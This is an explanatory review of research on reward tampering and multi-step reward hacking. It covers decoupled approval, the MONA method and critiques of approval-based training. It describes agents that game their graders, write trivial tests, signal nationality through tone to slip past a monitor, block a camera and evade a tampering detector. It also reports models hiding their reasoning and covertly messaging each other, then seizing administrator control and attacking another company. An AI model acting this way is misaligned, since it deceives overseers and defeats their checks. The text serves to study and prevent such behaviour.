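| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with secure feedback gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% presumably comes from bumping into them. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from an accident, and recommend comparing each agent with a baseline like this one. Compared with this baseline, decoupled policy gradients showed no sign of an incentive to tamper.

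Most of the reduction in tampering came from switching from ordinary rewards to approval, which cut it from 78% to 18% with policy gradients. Decoupling cut it further, to 6%. The agent trained on ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The approval agents gathered apples as intended until their route happened to pass a block, and then picked it up or threw it. With γ = 0, an agent has no incentive to walk toward a block for a high score ten steps later, but once it stands beside one, a single action can raise the score that reinforces that action.

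The cleanest comparison is between approval with and without decoupling, because those agents differ only in which action the approver rates. The agent trained on ordinary rewards differs in another way, since it had to find the solution itself, whereas the approval agents learned from a network that could already solve the task. The drop from 18% to 6% is larger than the variation between seeds, which was under 3% for these agents, though two seeds is very few. The returns of 13.4 and 13.7 are too close to show a difference.

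The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent it hadn't trained with. Uesato and colleagues then trained a new agent, penalizing it whenever the detector flagged possible tampering and ending the episode if the signal was strong. This agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without the detector stopping it.

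In a second task, Seek-Avoid, decoupling made no clear difference. The approver had learned to penalize tampering, and every approval-trained agent, decoupled or not, tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes. An approver who recognizes tampering may therefore be enough protection in some tasks. Decoupling matters most when the approver can't recognize tampering and opportunities to tamper lie along the agent's normal route.

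### Where the protection runs out

The proof fails if an action can raise its own scores more than those of other actions. Suppose pressing the button adds 10 to Hugh's rating of pressing but doesn't change his rating of working, which is always 1. If Arthur presses with probability q, the ratings of pressing average 10q. Training will then make Arthur stop pressing if q starts below 0.1. If q starts above 0.1, Arthur will press more and more, much like the agent whose prediction about hacking Hugh fulfilled itself.

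Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. They suspect that a weaker guarantee might hold as long as these self-promoting actions are rare, which fits the arithmetic above, but they didn't prove it. The simulator can't test this properly because its blocks can permanently shift all scores or change the current one, but can't permanently raise the scores for one chosen action. Winning Hugh over to a bad idea would have roughly that effect.

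The method also assumes that Hugh's approval is accurate. Decoupling may make his job harder, since he has to imagine the consequences of an action that Arthur didn't take. The amount of feedback is another obstacle. A person rating one action per second would need more than three years without a break to rate 100 million actions. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based systems that learned an Atari bowling game and simple Minecraft levels from under 15 minutes of human feedback, so the number of ratings needed could be much lower.

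In a dangerous setting, the most serious limit of decoupling is that it affects only what Arthur learns. Hugh rates a separate draw, so Arthur still carries out actions that nobody has checked. A command that wipes a hospital's records does its damage the first time Arthur draws it, even if Hugh would have scored it very badly. Hugh could have stopped the command if he had rated it before Arthur carried it out.

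Tampering matters more as actions get bigger. Uesato and colleagues expect approval-trained systems to choose among high-level instructions, which people can rate more naturally than individual movements. One such instruction could start a long series of smaller steps that tamper with the feedback, as a single command can start a network attack. This is a good argument for decoupling and for keeping a veto over large actions.

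Finally, the proof concerns the average update in situations Arthur meets during training, so it doesn't show how a neural network will behave in unfamiliar ones.

### Ngo's doubt about tampering found by chance

Ngo worked on decoupled approval, but when he argued against myopic training he questioned how much this kind of protection matters. He accepted that a far-sighted agent will learn to seek out chances to raise its own scores, while a myopically trained one will mostly learn to use them when they come up.

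But Ngo doubted that reinforcement would be an important reason why capable agents tamper. If the designers took even basic precautions, the code that runs the training would be hard to get into, and an agent would be very unlikely to manage it by trying things at random. An agent that did manage it would already have understood what it was doing and intended to do it. To be a serious danger, it would also have to keep people from shutting it down. Ngo thought designers should worry about how an agent comes to have such intentions, and he didn't expect myopic training to help much with that.

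Ngo considered one way in which the training method might still matter. An agent that discovers how people trained it might adopt new aims as a result, as some people who learned about evolution began to justify behavior as natural. Ngo thought such arguments had little influence on people and would have little on AI, because an agent clever enough to understand its own training would already have largely settled goals. He called the whole line of thought very speculative. He treated persuading or misleading the overseer as a separate problem, because an agent could learn to do that gradually.

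The simulator provides some support for Ngo. Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples because agents that started too far away never discovered that tampering was possible. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which studies a language model that can rewrite the program grading it, also acknowledges that restricting the model's access to the tests is generally simpler than the paper's own remedy.

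Precautions are harder to take when the feedback comes from things the agent has to handle in its work. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs most of a trading firm, writes software for it and earns reward for its profits. Many of the firm's assets are hard to value, so a subtle change to the code that calculates profit could leave the firm believing it owns $1 million in assets that would sell for $10. Regularly selling everything would expose the error but would be very expensive. An AI could come across such a change in its ordinary work, without setting out to attack its training.

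Ngo's argument is therefore stronger for scores that designers can keep out of the agent's reach than for scores that depend on the work itself. If an agent already intends to tamper, decoupled approval does little beyond not rewarding the attempt.

### Tests since 2020

No test of decoupled approval itself appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence for it still comes mainly from the 2020 experiments. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe decoupled approval as similar to their own method but dependent on stronger assumptions. They also found that reward hacking returned when they computed approval from simulated outcomes.

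In the closest recent experiment, reported in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news in one sentence. In one condition, the model answered, graded its own answer, and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded its own answer, but its reward came from an external measure of quality. Any difference between the two should therefore come from tying the reward to the grade, rather than from self-grading itself.

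When its own grade was the reward, Llama's rewards on summaries rose to about 0.95 while their measured quality stayed near 0.05. With external rewards, quality was about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average quality. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't, so the model still graded its summaries far too highly even without that incentive. On arithmetic, Mistral got about 75% of the answers right while still inflating its grades.

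This supports the general idea of separating an action from the score that reinforces it. The separation was easier than in decoupled approval, though, because the model couldn't tamper with the external measure, whereas decoupled approval has to learn from scores that the agent may have corrupted. Africa and Ting also warn that a model that better understands its situation might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it. Decoupling wouldn't remove that motive, just as it wouldn't remove the motive of Ngo's agent that already wants to tamper.

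## Training long tasks one step at a time: the MONA method

A reward hack can take several steps, none of which looks wrong by itself. Suppose Arthur has to write a payroll program for Hugh and the tests Hugh will use to check it. If Arthur writes easy tests on Monday, it can pass them on Tuesday with a program that gets most people's pay wrong. The tests are correct and the program passes them all, so Hugh may not notice the errors until payday.

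Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. The agent follows a strategy its designers wouldn't want, which gets a high return only because at least two steps work together. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, they presented MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval," a method for keeping agents from learning such strategies, even ones the overseer wouldn't recognize.

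### The objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains Arthur toward the action with the highest expected return:

a = argmax E[r(s,a) + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

MONA trains Arthur toward the action with the highest score at the current step:

a = argmax E[r(s,a) + A(s,a)]

Here r(s,a) is Arthur's immediate reward for taking action a in situation s, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at the next two steps, and γ is the discount factor. A(s,a) is Hugh's approval score, which here covers only how useful he expects the action to be for the rest of the task, because r(s,a) already covers its immediate results. Hugh can also give a single number for both. MONA then amounts to Arthur's 2014 rule turned into a training method.

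As in the thermostat example, an agent trained this way can still learn to plan ahead, because Hugh gives higher scores to early actions that he expects to help later.

Suppose the payroll tests can earn up to 0.1 and the program up to 1, and Hugh scores the tests only for correctness. The results might be:

| | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
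| Easy tests | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

Ordinary training credits the choice of tests with the total, so it reinforces easy tests. With MONA, the program's score has no effect on how Arthur learns to write tests, and both kinds of test earn 0.09. Arthur therefore has no reason to switch to easy tests, but it also has no reason to prefer thorough ones unless Hugh's score accounts for thoroughness.

The quality of Hugh's forecasts limits how well a MONA agent can do. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if A(s,a) is exactly the discounted return Arthur would get by acting optimally afterward. The sum r(s,a) + A(s,a) is then the optimal long-run value from Ngo's argument.

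Farquhar and colleagues also consider forecasts of how well a particular human expert would do from each point onward. An agent that always picks the action with the highest forecast does at least as well as the expert from every situation. For example, an expert programmer may have a habit of starting jobs in a way that makes the rest harder. An imitator would copy the habit, but a MONA agent would choose the start from which the expert would do best. MONA can therefore do better than imitation, but they thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to get a surprise like AlphaGo's Move 37 this way.

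### Which later events the agent has a reason to control

The main safety argument for MONA is a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. Farquhar and colleagues find these incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent has an incentive to control an event if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that event, to a score that counts in training.

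Number the steps of a task from 1 to T, and suppose the agent is choosing its action at step i. Farquhar and colleagues prove that:

- An ordinary agent has an incentive to control the situation and the reward at every step from i to T.
- A MONA agent has an incentive to control the situation, the reward and the approval score at step i, but not the situations or rewards from step i + 1 onward.

The proof traces the arrows in a causal diagram. Arthur's action changes the situation, which changes later situations and the rewards they bring. Ordinary training counts those later rewards, so Arthur has a reason to influence everything that leads to them. MONA doesn't count them when it reinforces the present action. No arrow runs from later events to the present approval score either, because Hugh gives the score without seeing what happens.

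So on Monday Arthur gains nothing from writing tests that will be easy to pass on Tuesday, but it still gains from making Hugh overestimate how good the tests are, because Hugh's score for Monday counts. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, so an agent could still carry out a multi-step hack for some other reason, such as a goal it acquired earlier.

### Tests that were too easy

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings, each built so that a multi-step hack would be rewarded. In every setting, they scored an ordinary agent and a MONA agent the same way. The only difference was whether later scores could reinforce earlier actions.

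The first setting resembles the payroll example. The agent, a language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a small programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote a program and was scored on the share of its own tests that the program passed. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They trained on 649 problems, held back 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

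After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times, then a program that passed it without solving the problem. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. It scored lower than the ordinary agent on the tests the agents wrote, but higher on a separate set of good tests that neither agent saw.

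The MONA agent could still have cheated in a single step by writing a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. A penalty for long programs discouraged this. In a longer project, where nobody has thought of the right penalty, MONA would not protect against such single-step cheating.

### Loan decisions with a hidden signal

In the second setting, the agent read a loan application and wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. It then read only its own summary and accepted or rejected the application. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash monitored the summaries and penalized any hint of nationality.

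Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that nationality would be a tempting clue. They first marked an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise. They then reversed the mark for a random 30% of applications, and made everyone marked "accept" Welsh and everyone marked "reject" English. Cash flow therefore predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was

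0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The MONA agent reached roughly this score. The ordinary agent did better, which should have been impossible without knowing the nationality. Both agents almost never triggered the monitor, with average penalties below 0.002 out of 1.

The researchers tested whether nationality was affecting the decisions by changing it in each application and keeping everything else the same, including the answer they counted as correct. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. The ordinary agent had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English. All five runs of each method showed this pattern.

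The monitor's penalty for openly mentioning nationality may not explain why the agent hid the signal. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still used tone instead. The researchers think the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality, so it learned to use tone first.

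The researchers also tested how much the hack depended on cooperation between the two steps by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy could exploit the ordinary agent's summaries nearly as well as the agent could, so a slanted summary was enough to sway an untrained model. By the end, the agent made much better decisions from its own summaries than the copy did, because it had learned both to write a signal into them and to read it.

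### Blocking the camera

The third setting was a simple game on a 4×4 grid, which let the researchers test longer sequences of actions. The agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the game when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the blocking box as well.

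Each box added 1 to the reward and each step subtracted 0.01. A game lasted at most 50 steps, so the extra moves for the hack could subtract no more than 0.5, while the extra box added 1. The hack therefore always increased the total reward if the agent could carry it out in time.

To produce the approval scores, Farquhar and colleagues first computed a policy that pushed in a single box as intended, then scored each action by how well that policy would do afterward. With these scores, the MONA agent pushed in one box, while agents that counted rewards further ahead learned to block the camera.

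They then added random errors to the scores. As the errors grew, the agent had to look more steps ahead to do the task, and looking further ahead made hacking more likely. Even when the errors were large, they found an intermediate range of steps where the agent usually did the task without hacking. This is encouraging, but they could choose that range because they knew what the hack looked like. Random errors are also fairly mild, because they don't consistently favor one bad plan the way a false belief of Hugh's might.

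To test whether MONA worked in this game only because the agent never happened to try the hack, the researchers started one set of runs from a policy that always hacked. The MONA agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as it needed from scratch. The researchers plotted the best of three runs and reported that the others looked similar. The result suggests that MONA changes what training reinforces, and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the hack.

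A fourth setting gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of colluding, including hidden signals in their bids, but didn't settle on any. Ordinary and MONA agents ended up bidding the same way, so there was no multi-step hack for MONA to prevent.

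### Why forecasts must not come from results

Hugh might forecast better if he could play out the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan setting. They gave the agent's summary to an untrained copy of the model, let the copy decide, and used the result as the summary's approval score. Hacking returned, as the agent learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones.

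The copy had no reason to cooperate, but the slanted summaries influenced it anyway. In the theorem's terms, playing out the decision adds an arrow from a later event back to the present approval score, which gives the agent a reason to control that event.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct an approval score, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How Hugh arrives at the score | What can go wrong |
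|---|---|
| 1. He predicts how he would finish the task himself, and how much the action would help | Arthur gets no credit for good plans that Hugh couldn't carry out |
| 2. He predicts how useful the action will be if Arthur continues, without watching Arthur do it | Hugh may approve of a bad plan that looks good |
| 3. He asks a stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee that a hack will score well and not tell him |
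| 4. He finishes the task himself, in a realistic simulator or for real, and scores the result | Arthur can nudge him into completing a hack without noticing |
| 5. He lets Arthur finish the task in a simulator and scores the result | Arthur has a reason to use any hack that works in the simulator |
| 6. He lets Arthur finish for real and repeats the calculation that ordinary training would make | Nothing separates this from ordinary training |

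They expect that predicting an action's usefulness, as in row 2, will often be the right choice, and they used such scores in their main experiments. Row 2 gives Arthur more freedom than row 1 because judging a plan is usually easier than carrying it out. The loan failure is an example of row 4, with the untrained copy taking Hugh's role.

Row 3 shows that a more accurate forecast can be less safe. Suppose Hugh sets up a market on how well each loan summary will score. A trader who spots the hidden nationality signal will bet on a high score, and the market's forecast will be correct. Hugh then approves of the summary without learning why traders expected a high score. To judge the summary safely, he also needs to know what the forecast is based on.

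### How large a step should be

MONA gives no protection within a step, so step size matters a great deal. A step could be a click, a message or an hour of work. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps as large as the overseer can judge accurately, but safely below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable damage in one step. An afternoon's work might be acceptable for a weak agent, but a safe step for a very capable one could be so short that it seriously restricts the agent, and nobody knows how short it would have to be.

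Designers can also keep the step size fixed and let the agent count a few more rewards. This variant, M-step myopia, trains each action on the rewards from the next M steps and leaves everything after that to Hugh's forecast:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(M−1) × r_(M−1) + approval

The approval score applies to the situation the agent has reached by then. Setting M to 1 gives MONA, and extending M to the end of the task gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

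The cutoff is sharper than ordinary discounting. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away still counts for about half a percent of its value, so a large enough reward can influence the present action. With M = 10, that reward has no direct weight. When M is above 1, later rewards can still affect the present action indirectly, because they shape how the agent will behave at the steps in between. Farquhar and colleagues say this effect is hard to predict, though they expect it to be milder than that of full long-term optimization.

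In another version of the game, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could look without learning to hack. A designer who knew that the simplest hack took 20 steps could therefore safely allow some planning. In practice nobody knows this number, so the MONA paper advises a conservative guess.

A shorter horizon is not always safer or less effective. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and earns a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with a total of −91. Similarly, a short-sighted agent can start a long hack by accident because the early steps score well. Farquhar and colleagues therefore could not prove that MONA rules out a whole class of hacks, but they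 consider an accidental hack much less dangerous than one the agent has been trained to find.

### A learned overseer in the camera game

In the camera game, the approval scores came from a policy that already knew the right behavior. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when a learned model provides the scores instead.

Heath first confirmed the original contrast using the MONA team's released results from neural-network training, without retraining the agents. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of games and did what its designers intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked and did the intended thing in 99.9%. Heath did rerun the simpler version, which computes the best action from a table.

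For the learned overseer, Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled moves. One estimated the chance that a move was part of intended behavior, and the other estimated the chance that it was part of a hack. The approval score was the first estimate minus the second, so a move with a 60% chance of being intended and a 10% chance of being a hack would score 0.5.

The best agent trained this way also never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath notes that the agent may have been too incompetent to hack, and that longer training could improve its performance or bring the hacking back.

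Heath's classifiers also learned from examples labeled as hacks. MONA's main attraction is that it should work when the overseer can't recognize the hack, and this experiment did not test that.

### MONA and RLHF

Standard RLHF is close to MONA because it treats a whole response as one step with no later rewards. If the rater scores a response partly by how well it will serve the user afterward, the rating is also partly a forecast.

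The difference appears when an agent has to take many steps. Suppose Arthur is booking a trip and starts by asking Hugh for his travel dates. A rater who considers only how pleasant each message is might prefer a friendly greeting. A MONA overseer would score the question highly because Arthur will need the dates later. If the trip turned out well, ordinary multi-turn training would reinforce the question along with anything else Arthur did, including slanting its description of the hotels. MONA also allows an automatic reward for a step's immediate result, such as a program that runs, so a human rating needn't be the only signal.

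*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) cites earlier findings that rewarding only the next turn can improve that turn at the expense of the whole conversation. Hugh's forecasts are supposed to correct this weakness. In the paper's own experiments, training over several turns didn't prevent reward hacking. The reward model's scores kept rising while performance on a separate evaluation improved and then declined. Many of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once, appeared in both single-turn and multi-turn training. MONA would not remove tricks like these, because each one works within a single message.

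### What a short horizon costs

A MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than an ordinary agent with the same feedback, because only the ordinary agent tries to maximize the total. It is harder to say how much real performance the MONA agent loses. In the programming experiment, it did better at the actual task, since much of the ordinary agent's score came from cheating. On a task with a reliable score, MONA could at best match ordinary training.

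Recent work on language-model agents shows how much can depend on later rewards. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do tasks across several apps. After every turn, they reran the task's automatic checks and rewarded the turn by the change in the share of checks passed. Suppose a user wants a wake-up alarm moved earlier and all other alarms turned off. The agent needs to look up the list of alarms to do this, but it earns nothing for that step because only changes such as moving the alarm pass a check.

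An agent trained only on these immediate rewards would have no reason to look up the list. Ma and colleagues solve this by rewarding each turn for all later progress and for the final result, without discounting. When they discounted later rewards, agents finished sooner but failed more of the hard tasks. With the largest model, a competing method that used the same progress rewards with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 completed 57% of the tasks in the standard test set, compared with 79% for the undiscounted method and 75% for a common method that rewards only the final outcome. Ma and colleagues attribute the competing method's poor results to its discount.

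These figures are a reason to be wary of short horizons, but they don't measure how much performance is lost by using MONA, because none of the agents had an overseer who could foresee that the list would be useful. A sensible overseer would score that lookup highly, and could do so with little knowledge of programming. The loss should be larger for tasks where the value of an early step is hard to see, such as choosing which experiment to run first in a long research project.

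MONA also needs a score for every step, whereas an outcome check needs one per task. In the programming and loan experiments, a language model supplied the early scores cheaply. But such scores can cause problems. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) covers agents that edit videos and earn extra reward for working in ways a judge scores highly. After about 30 updates, the judge's scores kept rising while the finished videos got worse. The agents may have spent so many of their limited turns on inspection and reflection that they had too few left to finish. Phasing out the judge's scores between updates 20 and 30 helped.

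This wasn't a test of MONA, because the agents also trained on the final outcome. A MONA overseer could stop approving further inspection when the turns were running out, but would have to keep track of them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that adding up future step scores is a primary cause of this kind of hacking, and that using the lowest future score instead greatly reduces it. MONA doesn't add up future scores, so Arthur can't make an earlier action look better by adding more well-rated steps after it.

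### Whether the events of 2026 change the advice

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training current systems with MONA. They thought companies could still detect and fix most reward hacks before serious harm occurred, so better monitoring was a cheaper first response. They expected the case for MONA to grow stronger once agents could hide their hacks or prevent people from fixing them.

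They made an exception for cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it. For example, if a scanner catches an agent earning money through fraud, ordinary training may favor a version of the fraud that the scanner misses. MONA gives the agent no credit for the money it makes later, so disguising an action helps only if it makes the action look more useful at that step.

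Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), presents myopic training with approval as a way to reduce reward hacking when overseers can't detect it, but calls for more experiments on how much this reduces performance. In its account of the programming example, easy tests don't get an especially high score because they look less useful than tests with good coverage, even if the overseer doesn't notice that they are exploitable.

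In online discussion, a critic doubted that MONA would be worth the lost performance, even for the systems that companies might soon use to speed up safety research. The critic expected people to be able to see such systems' serious hacks, and thought that if companies were going to give up performance, they should do it for other precautions, such as using weaker models where possible. Evidence of catastrophic hacks that nobody could see, or a very small loss of performance, would have changed the critic's mind.

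A defender replied that people can see the damage from a hack without recognizing its cause. A coding agent might learn to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. When the programs later fail, the company may blame bad luck and fix each failure separately. If a MONA agent's code failed less often, the company would have a practical reason to use that agent, even if it never identified the hack. The defender also argued that designers should practice giving good forecasts before they urgently need them, because a first attempt would probably work badly.

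Several events in 2026 bear on this disagreement. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says several sources saw exploits become more complex and involve more steps. In one case, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training. They used it to pass messages to each other and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the activity caused a crash in early July. The company removed the access, fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterward, the models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

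This weakens the 2025 assumption that companies can find and fix hacks as they appear. OpenAI missed this hack for two months, and its fix lasted only days. The critic still has a point, since OpenAI eventually noticed it and could have paused training without using MONA.

It isn't clear that MONA would have prevented the attack. Under ordinary training, a high score can reinforce an earlier message that helped the agent get it. Under MONA, the message would be reinforced only if an overseer thought sending it was useful. That removes one way training could reinforce the behavior, but it wouldn't remove a habit of seeking exploits that the models already had for other reasons. MONA would also have required scoring each step, and a competent overseer doing this might have noticed the messages anyway. Some of the benefit would then have come from closer supervision instead of the shorter horizon.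 An experiment could separate these effects by giving two agents the same step-by-step scores and letting later rewards reinforce earlier steps in only one of them, as Farquhar and colleagues did on a small scale.

Rogero also reports that training a model against monitors of its written reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning while it continues to hack. This matches advice that Farquhar and colleagues did consider relevant in 2025. The advice is that developers who train a system against a monitor shouldn't also optimize it over the whole task unless they can accept hidden reasoning.

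Most published training methods take a different approach from MONA. Ma and colleagues describe a single reward for the final outcome as the standard method for long tasks, and *Self-Credit* (2026) likewise starts from agents that get a reward of 0 or 1 for their final answer. Researchers now often add scores for individual turns, but usually to help agents reach the outcome. *TRACE* (2026) credits each turn with estimated progress over the next few turns, which looks a little like M-step myopia. It then adds the reward for the final outcome to every turn's signal, so an early step can still gain reward from a hack that succeeds at the end.

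The events of 2026 are a stronger reason to test MONA than to adopt it. In the original experiments, language-model agents took only two steps, and no further tests on such agents appear to have been published. Companies therefore have little basis for estimating how much performance they would lose, or how many hacks they would avoid, by using MONA on tasks with dozens of steps.

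## Mistaken approval under strong optimization

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking, in which Arthur gets a high score for a single bad action because Hugh, or Arthur's model of Hugh, is mistaken about it. Christiano argued for approval-direction partly on the grounds that such mistakes usually do little harm. His critics doubted that this would remain true once a capable agent searched hard for the highest score.

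### Why Christiano expected mild failures

Christiano's argument, which he spread over two posts on Arbital, goes roughly like this:

1. Arthur does whatever it expects Hugh to rate highly. A mistake about the ratings changes what Arthur does, but doesn't give it a project of its own to defend.
2. Careless ratings therefore make Arthur lazy, not hostile.
3. Even a weak model of Hugh can learn that he disapproves of actions that hurt him or take control away from him.
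4. A roughly correct model will also predict that Hugh likes being asked and dislikes being manipulated. Arthur therefore asks, and the answers help correct its remaining mistakes.

He pictured the right interpretation of human preferences as a target in the middle of a "massive crater" of good enough interpretations. Designers only have to land somewhere in the crater, because an agent that starts there will keep asking questions and end up in the same place.

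Christiano applied similar reasoning to the case where Arthur turns out to be smarter than Hugh expected. Hugh's ratings would hold Arthur back and waste its ability, but people could fix that by trial and error.

Christiano also noted exceptions. Hugh might not notice a mistake if he approved of actions that concealed it. And if the designers accidentally described another intelligent overseer instead of Hugh, that overseer would approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, so that he wouldn't correct the error. Christiano thought a faulty description of Hugh was unlikely to fit another mind as clever as Hugh's.

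The argument is most convincing when Hugh's mistakes come from carelessness, and weaker when he has a consistent bias. If he always rates confident reports above honest ones, Arthur will write confident reports, and Hugh won't see them as failures.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The third step assumes that Arthur's model of Hugh extends to new situations the way a person's would. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano reported that Yudkowsky doubted this. The model might predict that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, but define utility differently than they do. It could then predict that Hugh would approve of something terrible.

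Suppose Hugh has approved of painkillers, softer chairs and safer kitchen knives. A model could learn the rule "Hugh approves of whatever reduces suffering" and predict his ratings well for years. But the rule would also predict a high rating for killing Hugh painlessly, because he could not suffer once he was dead.

Christiano was unconvinced. This would plainly be a bad prediction about Hugh, even comically bad to a human. The risk depends on how hard it is for a machine to notice that the prediction is wrong, or at least uncertain. Christiano recognized that the error might look obvious to us only because we are humans predicting humans, but he still thought it was easy to predict that people won't generally endorse actions that leave them dead.

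In another exchange on Arbital, Christiano treated the dispute as empirical. If a user says "paint all the cars pink," an act-based agent takes the instruction as evidence about which steps the user would approve of. People reject plans with huge side effects, and he wanted the agent to learn this from their judgments. He preferred to turn as many safety problems as possible into learning problems, then find out which ones were hard.

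Yudkowsky worried that nobody could settle the question in time. If early systems made strange mistakes, Christiano could say that better prediction would fix them. If simple systems did well, Yudkowsky could say that the tests were too similar to the training to show how a superhuman system would behave. He didn't object to trying both approaches in parallel.

Yudkowsky later described the worry in terms of "weird squiggles." A system trained on human labels will mostly match them, but it will go wrong on certain odd inputs, much as image classifiers misread subtly altered pictures. He didn't expect a realistic amount of extra computing power to remove these errors, and he thought a powerful search would find them. Christiano replied that researchers could work out many of the problems on smaller systems first. He gave more than a one-in-three chance that alignment is a task where a method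 keeps working as systems grow, and he took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that it isn't.

### One bad letter in 10,000

Ryan Carey, commenting on the same post as Yudkowsky, accepted Christiano's claim for the kinds of actions people ordinarily take. But an agent that searches for the action with the highest score can go beyond these, and Carey expected it to find extreme actions that nobody had foreseen, some of them catastrophic.

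Suppose Hugh wants a letter to customers who haven't paid, and Arthur has 10,000 possible drafts. Hugh's scores for 9,999 of them are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and Arthur predicts every one exactly. The last draft comes with a fake court order. Hugh would give it 0.05, but Arthur has never seen him react to a forged legal document. The letter looks firm and official, so Arthur predicts 0.97.

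By most standards this is a superb model of Hugh. Its average error is 0.92/10,000, or less than 0.0001, and a test on 100 random drafts would miss the problem 99 times out of 100. But if Arthur compares all the drafts, it sends the fake court order. A weaker search does much better:

| Drafts Arthur compares | Chance that the fake order is among them | Hugh's average score for the letter Arthur picks |
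|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.05 |

Searching helps a lot at first. After about 100 drafts there is little left to gain, and searching further mainly makes Arthur more likely to find the draft it misjudges.

Christiano's point about uncertainty applies here too. The danger comes from predictions that are both wrong and confident, because Arthur can avoid the fake order without knowing that Hugh would hate it. If Arthur thought there was a 90% chance that Hugh would rate the order 0.97 and a 10% chance that he would rate it 0.05, its expected score would be 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.878, and Arthur would choose the best ordinary draft instead.

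Showing Hugh the letter before sending it would also work, because the real Hugh would reject it. It wouldn't work if the mistake were Hugh's own. For example, if the letter cited a law that sounds real but doesn't exist, Hugh might read it and enter a rating of 0.97 himself.

### Turner's argument about graders

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, made a more general argument in 2022. He considered designs in which an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" scores them. If the actor's only goal is high grades, it has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. Turner was about 95% confident that people won't manage to train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor.

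He gives the example of a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She could make her son care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or she could make him care about working hard. If the son cares about her judgment, he gains by finding its blind spots. If he cares about working hard, he can still be wrong about what hard work is, but he isn't looking for ways to be wrong.

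The actor can get mistaken approval without tampering with anything. Suppose a plan's grade is what Albert Einstein would say about it after thinking it over. No one can hack a hypothetical Einstein, but he would still overrate some plans. Turner did not object to using grades to train an agent, as long as getting high grades doesn't become the agent's goal.

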